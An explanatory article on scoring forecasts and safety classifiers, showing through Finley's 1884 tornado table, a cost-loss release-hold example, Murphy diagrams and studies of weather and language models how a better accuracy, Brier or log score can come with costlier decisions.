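# When accuracy scores improve and decisions get worse: scoring safety classifiers and forecasters

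## What an accuracy score counts and what a decision costs

Forecast verification is the practice of comparing forecasts with what happened and giving the match a numerical score. Meteorologists worked out much of it in the 1880s, and people who test medical diagnoses or the safety of AI systems now use largely the same arithmetic. A score helps people choose between two forecasters or check that a new version of a system improves on the old one. People also use scores to decide whether a forecast is good enough to act on, which can mislead them because the usual scores leave out the losses from acting and from not acting. A forecaster's score can improve while the people who act on the forecasts lose more from their mistakes.

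### Terms, with a small calculation for each

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.8 for an 80% chance of rain tomorrow. If the forecaster is competent, it should rain on about forty of every fifty days given an 80% chance.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A safety classifier might read people's messages to a chatbot and flag the harmful ones. Many classifiers compute a probability or a similar score, then flag every case above a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier flags a message that scores 0.7 but not one that scores 0.4.

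Suppose such a classifier reads 200 messages, of which 10 are harmful, and flags 12, of which 7 are harmful.

- The **base rate** is the share of cases in which the event occurs, before anything is known about the single case: 10/200, or 5%.
- A **miss** is an event that nobody acted on. The classifier let 3 harmful messages through, so it has 3 misses.
- A **false alarm** is an action where no event would have come. The classifier flagged 5 harmless messages, so it has 5 of these.
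- **Accuracy** is the share of yes/no calls that are right. The classifier was right about 7 harmful and 185 harmless messages, which makes 192/200, or 96%.

A classifier that flags nothing would be 95% accurate on the same messages. Accuracy also counts the 3 misses and the 5 false alarms equally, whatever the messages were about.

Probabilities need other scores. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% earns (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Over one day of each kind the score is the mean, 0.34. Lower is better. (Brier's original formula gives twice these values for a yes/no event, which is worth knowing when comparing scores from different papers.)

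The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 80% forecast scores 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not. Lower is again better, but the log score penalizes confident errors far more than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives 1% to an event and it happens, the log score is 4.61, and at 0% it is infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1.

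A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, take a forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance and reports some number *q*. The expected score is

0.3(1 − *q*)² + 0.7*q*² = (*q* − 0.3)² + 0.21.

A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from reporting 30%, 0.25 from reporting 10%, and 0.30 from reporting 0%, where lower is better. For any belief *p* and report *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is lowest only when *q* = *p*. The log score is also strictly proper. With the same 30% belief, the forecaster expects a log score of 0.61 from reporting 30% and 0.76 from reporting 10%.

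Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because an honest report does as well as any other in expectation, but many dishonest reports tie with it. Accuracy is computed on yes/no calls, so someone has to turn the probabilities into calls first, usually with a cut-off at 50%. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance and reports 30% gets a "no", and expects to be right 70% of the time. Reporting 0%, 5% or 49% would give the same "no" and the same expected accuracy. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who says 0% from one who says 49%, even though that difference is most of what anyone wants to know when the event is a serious accident.

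Some scores that look reasonable reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. One is the mean absolute difference between forecast and outcome, which is the Brier score without the squaring. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 30% but only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so this score rewards reporting 0% for unlikely events. A strictly proper score removes that incentive, but it does not guarantee that the forecaster with the better score is the better one to act on.

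### Finley's tornadoes

In July 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the episode. Twice a day from March to May, Finley declared each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, mostly for the next eight hours. He took a "favourable" forecast as correct if one or more funnel-shaped clouds passed clearly within the district during that time. His paper has no table of hits and misses in the modern form, but Murphy pooled the monthly figures into one:

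| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's four sets of forecasts (March, April and two for May) add up to exactly these counts, with Murphy's correction of an apparent slip in one total (549 for 540). Finley was right on 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. In Murphy's recalculation, the figures for the single sets range from 94.3% to 98.6%. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, has the same four counts but gives Finley's claimed range as 95.6% to 98.6%. The gap may arise because Finley seems to have averaged the districts' percentages instead of pooling all the forecasts.

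Objections came within weeks. In a letter to *Science* in August, signed "G", the writer pointed out that correct forecasts of no tornado made up most of the percentage. "G" added that an "ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. In *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, the statistician Beh (2024) suspects that "G" was G. K. Gilbert, who replied at greater length a month later, but acknowledges that nothing in the literature confirms it.

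In *Finley's Tornado Predictions*, Gilbert traced the fallacy to the assumption that forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes are equally difficult. Tornadoes were very rare, so a forecast of "none" was nearly always right. Someone who forecast no tornado on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. Gilbert's own measure left out the 2,680 correct negatives. He divided Finley's 28 hits by the 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, and got 0.228. He then corrected for chance by subtracting the roughly 1.8 tornadoes that 100 random warnings would hit (100 × 51/2,803) from both the numerator and the denominator, which leaves 0.216. Gilbert still thought the results showed "encouraging progress", as Beh quotes him.

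Later in 1884 the logician and philosopher C. S. Peirce published a two-page paper, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some share of the predictions and an ignorant one had made the rest at random, and asked what infallible share would reproduce Finley's table. That share is the fraction of tornadoes that Finley forecast minus the fraction of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast one, or 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. On both Gilbert's chance-corrected measure and Peirce's, someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero. Finley scores 0.216 on Gilbert's and 0.523 on Peirce's because the two measures treat missed tornadoes and false alarms differently, which matters when choosing a scoring rule.

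Finley made 95 errors (72 false alarms and 23 misses), while someone who never forecasts a tornado would make 51, all of them misses. Finley's warnings therefore avoided 28 misses but added 72 false alarms. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so he scores lower than someone who never forecasts a tornado. To score higher, he would need more than half of his warnings to come true, which is very difficult for something as hard to foresee as a tornado.

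Whether that was a bad trade-off depends on what people could do with a warning. Nichols, whom Murphy quotes at length, put this most plainly in 1890, when he wrote about the economic value of the Signal Service's forecasts. He argued that a probability that justifies a warning of tornadoes or destructive gales might not justify an ordinary weather forecast: "It is not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance" that decides whether a warning is wise. He also saw that the value of a forecast is the difference between how people fare when they use it and how they would have fared with what they already knew.

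### When acting is worth its price

Nichols's point has a simple formal version, which meteorologists call the cost-loss model. Suppose a harmful event has probability *p*. Someone can take a protective action that costs *C* and prevents all loss from the event. If they don't act and the event happens, they lose *L*.

- Acting costs *C*, whatever happens.
- Not acting costs *L* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *pL*.

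Acting is cheaper when *pL* > *C*, that is, when

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the decision threshold. If covering an orchard costs 30 and a frost would destroy fruit worth 100, the grower should cover the trees whenever the chance of frost exceeds 30%. If *C* is larger than *L*, the ratio is above 1, so covering the trees isn't worthwhile at any probability of frost.

The same threshold has a second form, in terms of what each mistake costs compared with the best choice in hindsight. After a false alarm the best choice would have been to do nothing, so the mistake cost *F* = *C*. After a miss the best choice would have been to act, which would have cost *C* anyway, so the mistake cost only the remainder, *M* = *L* − *C*. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which gives

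*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Substituting *C* and *L* − *C* turns this back into *C*/*L*. For the grower it is 30/(30 + 70), again 30%.

Writers on medical tests generally reason in the second form, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, a threshold of 5% means that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. In the cost-loss form, the same 5% means that the loss is 20 times the cost of acting. Both are correct, because treating a patient who has the disease avoids a loss of 20 but still has a cost of 1, which leaves a net benefit of 19.

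In the second form, the threshold is 50% when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad (*F* = *M*). Anyone who picks a forecaster by accuracy alone is treating the two errors as equally bad.

Peirce got some way towards this in 1884 when, besides his measure of success, he gave a formula for the average profit per prediction. Murphy thinks this was quite possibly the first analytical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy, restates the formula as the number of hits times the profit from a hit, minus the number of false alarms times the loss from a false alarm, all divided by the number of cases.

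We can apply the cost-loss model to Finley's table by assuming that taking shelter costs a district 1 unit and that a tornado with nobody sheltering costs 20. Following Finley means sheltering 100 times and suffering 23 tornadoes unprepared, which costs 100 + 460 = 560. Following a forecaster who never expects a tornado costs 51 × 20 = 1,020, and sheltering on every occasion costs 2,803. Peirce's formula gives the same difference between the two forecasters. A hit is worth 19 and a false alarm loses 1, so Finley's total profit is 19 × 28 − 72 = 460, or about 0.16 per forecast. At these stakes, following the forecaster who never expects a tornado costs the district almost twice as much as following Finley, even though that forecaster's accuracy is 98.2% and Finley's is 96.6%.

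In plain numbers, the less accurate forecaster costs the district 560 and the more accurate one 1,020.

Finley's forecasts beat both constant policies only for people whose threshold is between 0.9% and 28%. Those limits are how often tornadoes followed his "unfavourable" forecasts (23/2,703) and his "favourable" ones (28/100). Someone whose threshold is 40% is right to ignore his warnings and prefer the forecaster who never gives one, because the chance of a tornado after a warning is only 28%. At a threshold of 0.5%, a person is better off sheltering every time.

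The Signal Service banned the word "tornado" from official forecasts, partly because its observing network was limited and partly because it feared mass panic, according to a history of Finley's programme by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. If the harm from panic were large enough, the threshold for issuing a warning would rise above 28%. Finley himself wrote that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the districts, so some of his 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported.

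The threshold formula rests on assumptions, and two of them do most of the work.

The first is that the costs are known. Often they are not, and the radiotherapy paper calls profit and loss impossible to measure in most applications. People can instead try a range of costs. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage*, a study of bleeding after tonsil removal, tested its model at thresholds of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The researchers wanted thresholds above the usual bleeding rate of 0.8% to 3.5% but below the point where it would be unreasonable not to intervene. At the 5% threshold, a miss counts as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 20% it counts as 4 times as bad. A forecast that looks useful across the whole range is safe to use without settling the exact ratio, but if it looks useful only at one end, people still have to debate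 the costs.

The second assumption is that acting prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only a fraction *r*, acting costs *C* plus the expected remaining loss, *p*(1 − *r*)*L*, and is better than doing nothing only when *p* > *C*/(*rL*). The threshold therefore doubles if acting prevents half the loss. The figures for Finley's districts overstate the value of the warnings because storm cellars do not protect houses.

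The model also assumes the decision-maker cares about average cost, so that one loss of 20 is exactly as bad as twenty losses of 1. That is reasonable for a grower with many orchards and many seasons. If a single loss would be ruinous, the assumption is harder to defend, and the threshold should be lower than *C*/*L*.

### The release example

The same model applies to the release of AI systems. A deployment hold is a decision not to release a system, or to limit or suspend its use, until stated conditions are met. Suppose 20 of 1,000 release candidates would cause a serious incident if released. Holding a candidate causes a loss of 1 unit, through delay and lost use, and prevents any incident it would have caused. An incident after release causes a loss of 20 units. These numbers are invented and rounded to keep the arithmetic simple, and are not estimates of how often AI systems cause incidents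 or how large the resulting losses are.

The threshold is *C*/*L* = 1/20, so a developer should hold any candidate whose probability of causing an incident is above 5%. A needless hold costs 1, and failing to hold a bad candidate costs 19 more than holding it, which gives the same threshold, 1/(1 + 19).

Three policies show the range of possible results. In the accuracy column, a hold counts as a forecast of an incident and a release counts as a forecast of no incident.

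| Policy | Candidates held | Incidents | Total cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hold | 0 | 20 | 400 | 98% |
| Always hold | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0 | 20 | 100% |

Of the two policies that need no forecast, never holding has a lower expected cost than always holding. The 2% base rate is below the threshold, so a developer who knows nothing about a particular candidate does best to release it, at an expected cost of 0.4 units, compared with 1 unit for holding it. But if an incident cost 50 units instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 2%, the same as the base rate, and both policies would cost 1,000 units in total. Above 50 units, a developer with no forecast should hold every candidate.

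When each miss costs 20 units, a forecast can save at most 380, by cutting the total from 400 to 20. It saves anything only if it raises the estimated probability that some candidates are bad above 5%, which can still be far below 50%. Suppose a reviewer holds ten candidates, one of which is bad. Holding them costs 10 and prevents a loss of 20, so the total falls from 400 to 390. Accuracy also falls, from 98% to 97.2%, because the reviewer has removed one miss and added nine false alarms. If the reviewer instead held twenty candidates, one of them bad, the total would stay at 400, but accuracy would fall from 98% to 96.2%, a loss of 18 correct calls in 1,000.

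## How a better score can come with costlier decisions

In the release example, never holding a candidate is 98% accurate and costs 400 units. Suppose a screen flags 100 of the 1,000 candidates, including 18 of the 20 bad ones, and the developer holds all 100. The screen raises 82 false alarms and misses 2 bad candidates, so it is 91.6% accurate. But holding the flagged candidates costs 100 units and the two incidents cost 40, for a total of 140 units.

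A developer who chose by accuracy would drop the screen and pay almost three times as much. Choosing by accuracy would also mean dropping any other screen whose flags are correct less than 50% of the time but more than 5%, the developer's threshold, and paying more as a result.

Scoring the probabilities instead of the calls, with a strictly proper score, does not fully solve the problem. A forecaster can have better Brier and log scores than another and still lead to worse decisions.

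### Two calibrated forecasters

Forecasters A and B both assess the 1,000 candidates. Both are calibrated, meaning incidents happen as often as forecast. For example, 18% of the candidates to which A gives an 18% chance of an incident are bad.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast | 18% for 100 candidates (18 bad) | 100% for 10 candidates (10 bad) |
| Lower forecast | 0.22% for 900 candidates (2 bad) | 1.01% for 990 candidates (10 bad) |
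| Accuracy at a 50% cut-off | 98% | 99% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0168 | 0.0099 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.061 | 0.056 |
| Candidates held at the 5% threshold | 100 | 10 |
| Incidents | 2 | 10 |
| Total cost | 140 | 210 |

If the developer replaces A with B, accuracy rises by one percentage point, the Brier score improves by 41% and the log score improves by 9%, but the resulting decisions cost 50% more.

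The extra 70 units are easy to trace. Following B means 90 fewer holds, which saves 90, and eight more incidents, which cost 160.

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the forecasts, which is *p*(1 − *p*) in a calibrated group with forecast *p*. A's 100 candidates at 18% contribute 100 × 0.18 × 0.82 = 14.8 to its total squared error of 16.8, and dividing that total by 1,000 gives a score of 0.0168. B makes no error on its ten certain candidates, so its total of 9.9 comes from the other 990.

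B scores better because it gives ten bad candidates a probability of 100%. That certainty is of little use to the developer, because at a 5% threshold a candidate at 18% is held too. A's 100 candidates at 18% already include at least eight of B's ten, because A's other group contains only two bad candidates. For the same reason, they include at least eight of the other ten bad candidates, which the developer can't find using B because they are among 990 candidates at 1.01%.

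Recalibrating B would change nothing, since its probabilities already match the frequencies.

### What the Brier score averages

The reversal follows from how proper scores are built. If a person's decision threshold is *t*, a false alarm causes a loss of *t* and a miss causes a loss of 1 − *t*, compared with the best choice in hindsight. Both are measured as fractions of the loss from the event.

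Many people could receive the same forecast *p* but have different thresholds for acting on it, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each person acts if *p* is above their own threshold.

- If the event doesn't happen, everyone with a threshold below *p* has raised a false alarm. Adding up their losses gives the integral of *t* from 0 to *p*, which is *p*²/2.
- If the event happens, everyone with a threshold of *p* or more has missed it. Adding up their losses gives the integral of 1 − *t* from *p* to 1, which is (1 − *p*)²/2.

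Doubling these gives *p*² and (1 − *p*)², which are the two possible values of the Brier score. So for any set of forecasts,

Brier score = 2 × ∫₀¹ (mean decision loss at threshold *t*) d*t*.

Every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted average of decision losses over thresholds, and the scores differ only in their weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while accuracy at a 50% cut-off counts only the 50% threshold. The general result is usually credited to Schervish (1989), whose method in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* covers both the proper scoring rules and all simple choices between two actions. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) trace the idea back to 1966 in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* and extend it to other kinds of forecast.

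The Brier score is therefore the right measure for someone whose threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of its weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where a precaution costs more than half of the loss it prevents. Few people who worry about serious incidents have thresholds that high. Thresholds below 10%, such as the developer's, get a tenth of the weight. In *Calibration without labels in multiple testing*, Wadekar and Soloff (2026) derive a guarantee for the Brier score of their method. Because an individual decision-maker usually faces one particular trade-off, they also prove a separate guarantee for that case.

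For A and B, the comparison changes at four points:

| Threshold | What the forecasts lead people to do | Cheaper to follow | Share of the Brier gap | Share of the log-score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.22% | Both: hold everything | Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 0.22% to 1.01% | A: hold 100. B: hold everything | A | 0.00006 | 0.0041 |
| 1.01% to 8.9% | A: hold 100. B: hold 10 | A | 0.00056 | 0.0106 |
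| 8.9% to 18% | A: hold 100. B: hold 10 | B | 0.00075 | 0.0030 |
| Above 18% | A: hold nothing. B: hold 10 | B | 0.00672 | 0.0171 |

The crossing at 8.9% comes from the 90 extra holds made under A's forecasts. They prevent eight extra incidents, so they are worthwhile as long as the loss from a hold is less than 8/90, or 8.9%, of the loss from an incident. At the lower end, people using A's forecasts release 900 candidates that they would hold under B's, and two more incidents occur. Those releases are worthwhile once the loss from a hold is more than 2/900, or 0.22%, of the loss from an incident.

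A therefore has lower losses than B over less than 9% of the range of thresholds, and the losses there are small. In the Brier score, A's advantage adds up to about 0.0006 and B's to 0.0075. The difference accounts for the whole gap between A's score of 0.0168 and B's score of 0.0099. Nearly all of B's advantage comes from thresholds above 18%, which don't matter to a developer using a threshold of 5%.

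The log score weights each threshold by 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which is about 21 at 5% and only 4 at 50%. It therefore counts rare, damaging events more heavily. The result is much closer, with 0.0147 in A's favour and 0.0201 in B's, but B still comes out ahead. A score with most of its weight near 5% would put A first.

### Murphy diagrams

Ehm and colleagues recommend plotting the losses at every threshold before averaging across thresholds. Their Murphy diagram plots mean decision loss against the decision threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. It is named after Allan Murphy, the meteorologist who reconstructed Finley's tornado table.

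These are the heights of the two curves at several thresholds, multiplied by 1,000 so that they give the total loss over all candidates in units of one incident:

| Threshold | Holds that cost as much as one incident | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 100 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 5% | 20 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 8.9% | 11 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 5 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
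| 50% | 2 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

B's curve rises steeply to 9.9 at a threshold of 1.01%, then falls in a straight line to zero. A's curve rises slowly, crosses B's at 8.9%, peaks at 16.4 at a threshold of 18%, and then falls. The developer's total cost is the curve's height at 5% multiplied by the 20 units that an incident costs, plus the 20 units that holds would cost even with perfect foresight. This comes to 140 units for A and 210 for B.

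The area under each curve, before multiplying by 1,000, is half the Brier score. (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, by Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023, uses a scale on which the area equals the Brier score.) B has the smaller area, but each user's costs depend on the curve's height at one threshold, or over a short range of thresholds if the costs are uncertain. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) marks thresholds of 9.5% and 29.5% on its diagrams of next-day thunderstorm forecasts, so people with those thresholds can see which curve is lower there.

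If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well at every threshold. It therefore does at least as well on every proper score, however the score weights the thresholds, so a reversal is impossible. If the curves cross, each forecaster does better than the other at some thresholds and on some proper scores.

Theory rules out a crossing when two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know and one knows everything the other does and more. Ehm and colleagues cite a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that the better-informed forecaster is then at least as good at every threshold.

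In the release example, suppose that B's ten certain candidates are all among A's 100, and that a third forecaster has the information of both A and B. This forecaster gives 100% to the ten, 8.9% to the other 90 in A's group and 0.22% to the remaining 900. Its curve matches the lower of the A and B curves at every point, and its Brier score is 0.0093, better than either. The developer's loss with this forecaster is 140, the same as with A, and someone with a threshold of 20% has the same loss as with B.

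A and B each have information the other lacks. Ehm and colleagues expect similar situations in practice, where forecasts are rarely ideal and one forecaster's information may not include all of another's. A new version of a classifier that does better on some cases and worse on others is in the same position as B, so its better average score doesn't show which version leads to better decisions.

This check is quick because, with a finite set of forecasts, the curves can change direction only at the issued probabilities. Comparing the curves at those values and just to either side therefore covers every threshold. Sampling error is harder to handle. When Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, they plotted the difference between the curves with a 95% confidence band. The crossing of A and B at 8.9% depends on eight incidents, and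 in a real test a few more or fewer would move it substantially.

### The area under the ROC curve

Many evaluations of classifiers report another number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of bad cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged as the cut-off for a flag moves from high to low. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. The area is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

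A's area is 0.91 and B's is 0.75. A puts 90% of the bad candidates in the upper group and 92% of the harmless ones in the lower group, so it ranks the bad candidate higher in most pairs. B ranks half of the bad candidates above every harmless one and ties the other half with all the harmless ones. Ties count as half, so B's area is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5.

The ranking by area matches the ranking by the developer's costs only because the developer's threshold happens to be 5%. If an incident cost 5 units instead of 20, the threshold would be 20%, but the areas would still be 0.91 and 0.75. Following A would then mean holding nothing, at a cost of 100 units. Following B would cost 10 units for the holds and 50 for the incidents, which is 40 less than A.

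The area also depends only on the order of the forecasts. If A divided every probability by ten, the order would stay the same and so would the area. But the highest forecast would be 1.8%, so the developer would hold nothing, and the total cost would rise from 140 to 400.

The ROC curve is more useful than the area under it. Dimitriadis and colleagues show that the ROC curves of calibrated forecasters cross as many times as their Murphy curves do. The ROC curves of A and B cross once, so a developer can see from them that the better choice depends on the costs.

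### Weather forecasts in three simulated decisions

A and B are invented, so they show only that a reversal can happen. Raeth and Ludwig looked for one in real weather models in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025). They compared IFS ENS, the physics-based system of the European weather centre ECMWF, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Each model supplied 50 alternative forecasts of temperature and wind over Europe for every date in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. A simulated user took the action with the lowest expected cost according to the forecast, and Raeth and Ludwig then calculated what that action cost in the weather that occurred.

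In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants. The plants die below a critical temperature and are unharmed at 3 degrees above it. Raeth and Ludwig varied the critical temperature from −4 °C to 4 °C. On a scale of 10, the penalty is 10*r* for a missed frost and 10(1 − *r*) for needless protection. With *r* = 0.7, the grower should protect the plants once the expected damage exceeds 30% of a full loss. The heat task has the same form, with critical temperatures from 30 °C to 38 °C. In the wind task, an operator promises one of ten levels of power or switches the turbine off, and incurs a penalty for any shortfall.

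The conventional comparison used, among other measures, the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every possible cut-off on the temperature scale. The score therefore averages over temperatures as well as cost ratios, but a grower cares about only a narrow range of each.

In the frost task at 15 days, the two models had similar scores, but following the machine-learning model cost up to 15% less than following IFS for hardy crops, which have low critical temperatures, and up to 11% more for frost-sensitive crops. In the heat task at 10 days, the scores were again close, but the machine-learning model saved up to 9% at high critical temperatures.

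The wind task comes nearest to a true reversal. One day ahead, the machine-learning model had a slightly worse score but slightly lower costs. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is partly because IFS tends to overestimate the wind at that lead time, which is expensive for an operator who pays for shortfalls. Overall, they found only small differences in this task, and they conjecture that this is because the operator's choice depends on the whole range of wind speeds. That fits the threshold account, in which the more of the range a decision uses, the closer its costs come to the average.

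These results are good evidence that forecasts with similar scores can differ in cost by 10% or more, in opposite directions for different users. They are much weaker evidence that a clearly better score leads to higher costs, because the scores in the frost and heat tasks were mostly near-ties. The percentages are also the most extreme results from a grid of invented tasks. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather decision that someone had written down as a cost function, so the costs did not come from a real grower or city. They also checked each model against a different record of the actual weather (IFS against ECMWF's own analysis, the machine-learning model against a reconstruction called ERA5), which could account for some of the smaller differences.

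### Language models that can defer

Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, avoided the problem of imperfect records by generating 1,000 small artificial populations. They described each one to a language model, along with some evidence, and asked for the probability of an event. The request included the counts and the strength of the evidence, so they could calculate the correct probability exactly. They tested four systems: Jev, a commercial decision service; Kev, an open model with a similar purpose; and the base and post-trained versions of the small model Qwen3.5-4B.

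A rule turned each probability into a decision. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and *c* for declining to answer ("deferring"). With *c* = 0.10, the rule answers only if the model gives some answer a probability of at least 90%.

When the models had to choose among several categories, Kev had the most accurate probabilities of the four, but at *c* = 0.10 it lost more than the Qwen base model. On a subset of 200 worlds, Kev's expected Brier score was 0.62, against 0.75 for the base model (for several categories this score can go up to 2). Yet over the full set at *c* = 0.10, Kev lost 0.109 per world (95% interval 0.105 to 0.113), while the base model lost exactly 0.100 because it was never confident enough to answer and deferred every time. Kev answered in about 4% of worlds, and its expected error rate there works out at roughly a third, although the rule allows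 at most a tenth. At *c* = 0.40, Kev did slightly better than always deferring.

The difference is statistically clear but small, and the task left little room for a larger one. Even a system that knew the probabilities perfectly would have lost 0.090 at *c* = 0.10. The mechanism also differs from the one behind A and B, who are both calibrated. Kev's probabilities were better on average but badly overconfident in the few cases that led to action.

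Chen and Li also tested averaging, which many people use as a cheap way to improve forecasts. They asked for the probability of the same event in two ways, once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between two options. Write *p* and *p*′ for the two reports, *m* for their mean and *q* for the correct probability. Then

½[(*p* − *q*)² + (*p*′ − *q*)²] = (*m* − *q*)² + ¼(*p* − *p*′)².

The left side is the average squared error of the two reports. The squared error of their mean is smaller by a quarter of the squared gap between them, so reporting the mean always gives a better expected Brier score than picking one of the two at random.

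The decision can still get worse. In one of their examples, the correct probability was 0.694, and Jev gave 0.84 to the yes/no question and 0.97 to the two-option one. With *c* = 0.10, the 0.84 report leads to deferring, at a cost of 0.10, and the 0.97 report leads to answering "yes", at an expected cost of 0.306. Picking one of the two reports at random costs 0.203 on average. Averaging them gives 0.905, just over the 0.90 threshold for answering, so the decision is "yes" and the expected cost is 0.306. The expected Brier score, however, improves from 0.261 with random picking to 0.257 with averaging.

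Over all 1,000 worlds at *c* = 0.10, averaging cut the loss by 0.035 for Jev, 0.010 for Kev and 0.053 for post-trained Qwen compared with picking a report at random. It made no difference for the base model. Chen and Li had fixed five deferral costs in advance, giving 20 comparisons across the four systems. Averaging did worse in three of them, and the largest increase in loss was 0.0035, for post-trained Qwen at *c* = 0.40. In all three, deferring every time would have given a lower loss than either policy, so a sensible user wouldn't have relied on the model.

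Chen and Li then tried 99 deferral costs. For every system, averaging raised the loss at some of these costs. In 25 cases in total, it did so while both policies still beat deferring, and these are the cases that would matter to a user. But the confidence interval included zero in all 25, so the reversals could be due to chance. Chen and Li also added this analysis after they had collected the data.

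At *c* = 0.10, averaging did measurable harm. Using Jev's mean report cost 0.0024 more per world than using its yes/no report alone (95% interval 0.0008 to 0.0041), though both cost less than deferring. The guarantee doesn't cover this comparison. It only compares averaging with picking a report at random, which a user who already knows which question works better has no reason to do.

The largest reversal came from a small follow-up test in which Qwen reasoned before answering. Chen and Li compared 12 to 15 worlds for each of five types of request. For all five, reasoning improved the expected Brier score, raised the loss at *c* = 0.10 and lowered it at *c* = 0.40. On the 12 worlds with several categories, the loss at *c* = 0.10 rose from 0.10 to 0.39 because the model always committed to an answer when it reasoned first. The figures cover only the requests on which the model finished reasoning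 within its limit, and Chen and Li calculated no confidence intervals, so the result justifies little more than a larger test.

None of the four systems was very accurate, which leaves open how often better forecasters produce such reversals. Chen and Li prove that accuracy alone doesn't prevent them. In one example, deferring has a loss of *c* = 0.10 and there are two equally common worlds. In the first, the correct probability is 9% and the two reports are 9% and 13%. In the second, the correct probability and both reports are 1%. Picking a report at random gives an expected loss of 0.0525. Averaging the reports gives 11% in the first world, which leads to deferring and raises the expected loss to 0.055. Both policies are far better than always deferring, and averaging has the better expected Brier score. The same construction works with reports closer to the truth, but the extra loss shrinks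 with the error. For a yes/no event, a report that is off by δ can raise the expected loss above the best achievable by at most 2δ, or by at most δ if the only mistake is deferring instead of answering or answering instead of deferring.

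## Telling hedging from skill

Forecasters A and B both report what they believe. Suppose a third reviewer gives all 1,000 candidates a forecast close to 2%, the base rate. This reviewer may know more about some candidates but withhold it because 2% scores better. They may know nothing about individual candidates, in which case 2% is the honest answer. Or they may have learned that their earlier, bolder forecasts were too bold and moved them closer to the base rate. Knowing which explanation is right would tell a developer whether to change the scoring rule, look for a better-informed reviewer, or change nothing.

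### Why a forecast might sit near the base rate

In everyday speech, hedging means avoiding a commitment, so any forecast of 40% looks like a hedge. The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert also give a stricter definition, proposed by Murphy and Epstein in 1967, under which a forecaster hedges when the forecast differs from their own judgment. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% hedges by saying 20% to improve a verification score, but not by saying 50%. By this definition most yes/no forecasts are hedges too, since a forecaster who has to say "tornado" or "no tornado" is rarely certain. Scores usually improve when such a forecaster switches to probabilities, and Wilson and Ebert point out that this is because the forecaster can now say what they believe.

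Absolute error rewards false reports. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance can cut the expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 0%. If the developer scored A by absolute error, A's honest forecasts would average 0.034, while a report of 0% for every candidate would average 0.020. Failing to flag the 100 risky candidates would therefore improve A's score by about 40%. The developer would then hold no candidates and lose 400 units instead of 140.

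An honest but uninformed reviewer can look almost the same as one who is hedging. If they know only that 2% of past candidates caused an incident, they report 2% for each new one because that is what they believe.

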